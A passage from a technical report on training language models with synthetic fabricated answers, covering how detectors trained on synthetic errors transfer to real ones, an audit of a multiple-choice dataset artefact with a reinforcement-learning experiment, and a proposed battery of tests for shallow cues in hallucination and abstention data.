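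*Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts that Guerreiro and colleagues raised this concern about machine translation in 2023, when they argued that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real ones. They described real translations that repeated themselves or were partly or entirely detached from the source text. A near-miss edit changes only one detail, so it would never produce such a failure.

Studies have found that training on synthetic errors transfers partially to natural ones. *HalluGen* (2025) tested this in image restoration, where a model sharpens a degraded image and may add details that were never there. A detector trained on synthetic errors had an AUROC of 0.91 on synthetic errors that conflicted with the degraded image, 0.77 on synthetic errors that were consistent with it, and 0.73 on real outputs. Its F1 score fell further, from 0.95 and 0.76 on the two synthetic sets to 0.63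 on real outputs.

Lin and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The largest detector found all 20, despite training only on synthetic errors from a different conference. Because people wrote the errors in the test, the detector must have learned something besides the style of machine-written text. With only 20 cases, though, its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%.

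The detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the error-free real material. Counted by review, that is about 250 false alarms for 20 real errors. On the synthetic test, a detector of the same size trained on reviews from the same conference had wrongly flagged only about 5% of clean reviews. Some false alarms came from reviewers who had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review, a case the synthetic data didn't include. If a model trained to abstain generalised the same way, it would catch real gaps in its knowledge but abstain far too often. Neither study tested abstention, so this is only an analogy.

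### An artefact that training did not exploit

A cue in the data doesn't always cause harm. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited GooseReason-0.7M, which contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, code and science. For each question, the dataset's makers removed a passage from a real document and had a language model write plausible wrong replacements. Only the right answers are therefore original text, much as in the code data that paired programmers' lines with machine-written fabrications.

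Xin first trained a classifier on five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.562, slightly better than guessing. On code, it scored only 0.416. In all ten code questions Xin inspected, the wrong answer was a tiny edit of the right one, such as `<` changed to `>`. Edits this small barely change the style, which is an advantage of near misses over freely written fabrications.

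Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, one on the original questions and the other on a version in which a model had rewritten every option, right or wrong, so that style no longer indicated the answer. If the first copy had learned to prefer original text, it should be easier to mislead than the second when one original wrong answer is placed among rewritten options.

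| Test questions | Trained on original data | Trained on rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| All options rewritten | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten, with one wrong answer restored to its original text | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| Drop caused by the restored answer | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |

The restored answer misled the first copy no more than the second, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit the artefact. The evidence is weak, however. Both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and models that had learned so little had little chance to learn a shortcut. The two drops amount to about 19 and 24 of the 900 test questions. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run for each version of the data. The result also varied by subject, and on science questions the copy trained on original data had the slightly larger drop, at 6.3 points against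 5.0.

Xin's results may differ from those of the retrievers that collapsed because the cue was weaker. The retrievers were trained until they could detect authorship, which separated every positive passage from every negative in their data, whereas the measured difference in Xin's data was faint and the training was short. Measuring how well a cue predicts the label is a useful first step, but the developer still has to test whether the trained model relies on it.

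### A test battery

The right tests for a shallow cue depend on what the fabrication was paired with. If it was paired with a true answer, the cue is most likely in the responses. If it was paired with an abstention, the responses always differ, so the cue to test for is in the questions.

| Test | True answer over fabrication | Abstention over fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | Predict which answer is false from the answer alone, then from its length alone | Predict which questions are unknown from their topic, wording and length alone |
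| Matched edits | Have the generator rewrite true answers without making them false | Match each unknown question with a known one in the same words |
| Unseen generator | Use fabrications written by a different model | Use unanswerable questions written by a different model |
| Natural errors | Use wrong answers that models gave in normal use | Use questions that the model got wrong before training |
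| Removed instructions | Remove or reword any request to be accurate | Remove or reword the permission to abstain |

The baselines take little compute and can run before any training. A classifier given "1 April" and "2 April" without the question should do no better than chance. If it does better, the data contains a cue, and the developer can rewrite or rebalance the examples. This test is uninformative for abstention pairs, since any classifier can tell "I don't know" from a date. A classifier given only the type of question, such as "birthday" or "capital", is more informative for those pairs. Leaving out names matters because an obscure name is legitimate evidence that the model may not know the answer.

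Matched edits show how much of a good score depends on style. For example, a trained model might prefer the true answer to the fabrication in 90% of pairs, but in only 60% after the generator rewrites the true answers, turning "1 April" into "the first of April". Guessing would give 50%, so the model's lead over guessing has shrunk from 40 points to 10, and most of it depended on the original wording. Xin's rewritten questions offer a template for this test. For code, Xin changed only names, comments and layout, because a general rewrite might have repaired the bug that made an answer wrong. For abstention, the equivalent is to ask for Holdner's and Einstein's birthdays in identical words and check that the model treats them differently.

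Testing with a new generator can show whether the model relies on patterns specific to the old one, but all generators may share a style, so natural errors are still needed. These are slow to collect where they are rare, as with the 20 among 1,161 reviews. They are easier to find for abstention, because the developer can sample the model's answers before training and set aside questions the model reliably gets wrong. The test also needs questions the model reliably gets right, to reveal false alarms like those in the real reviews.

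The last test should compare the model before and after training on the same known and unknown questions, with the original instruction, a reworded one and no instruction. If the trained model abstains on Holdner's birthday only when the prompt permits it, the training has taught it to follow that instruction. This may be acceptable in a product whose developer controls the system prompt, and Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction there. People who download an open model write their own prompts, and many won't think to mention that "I don't know" is allowed.
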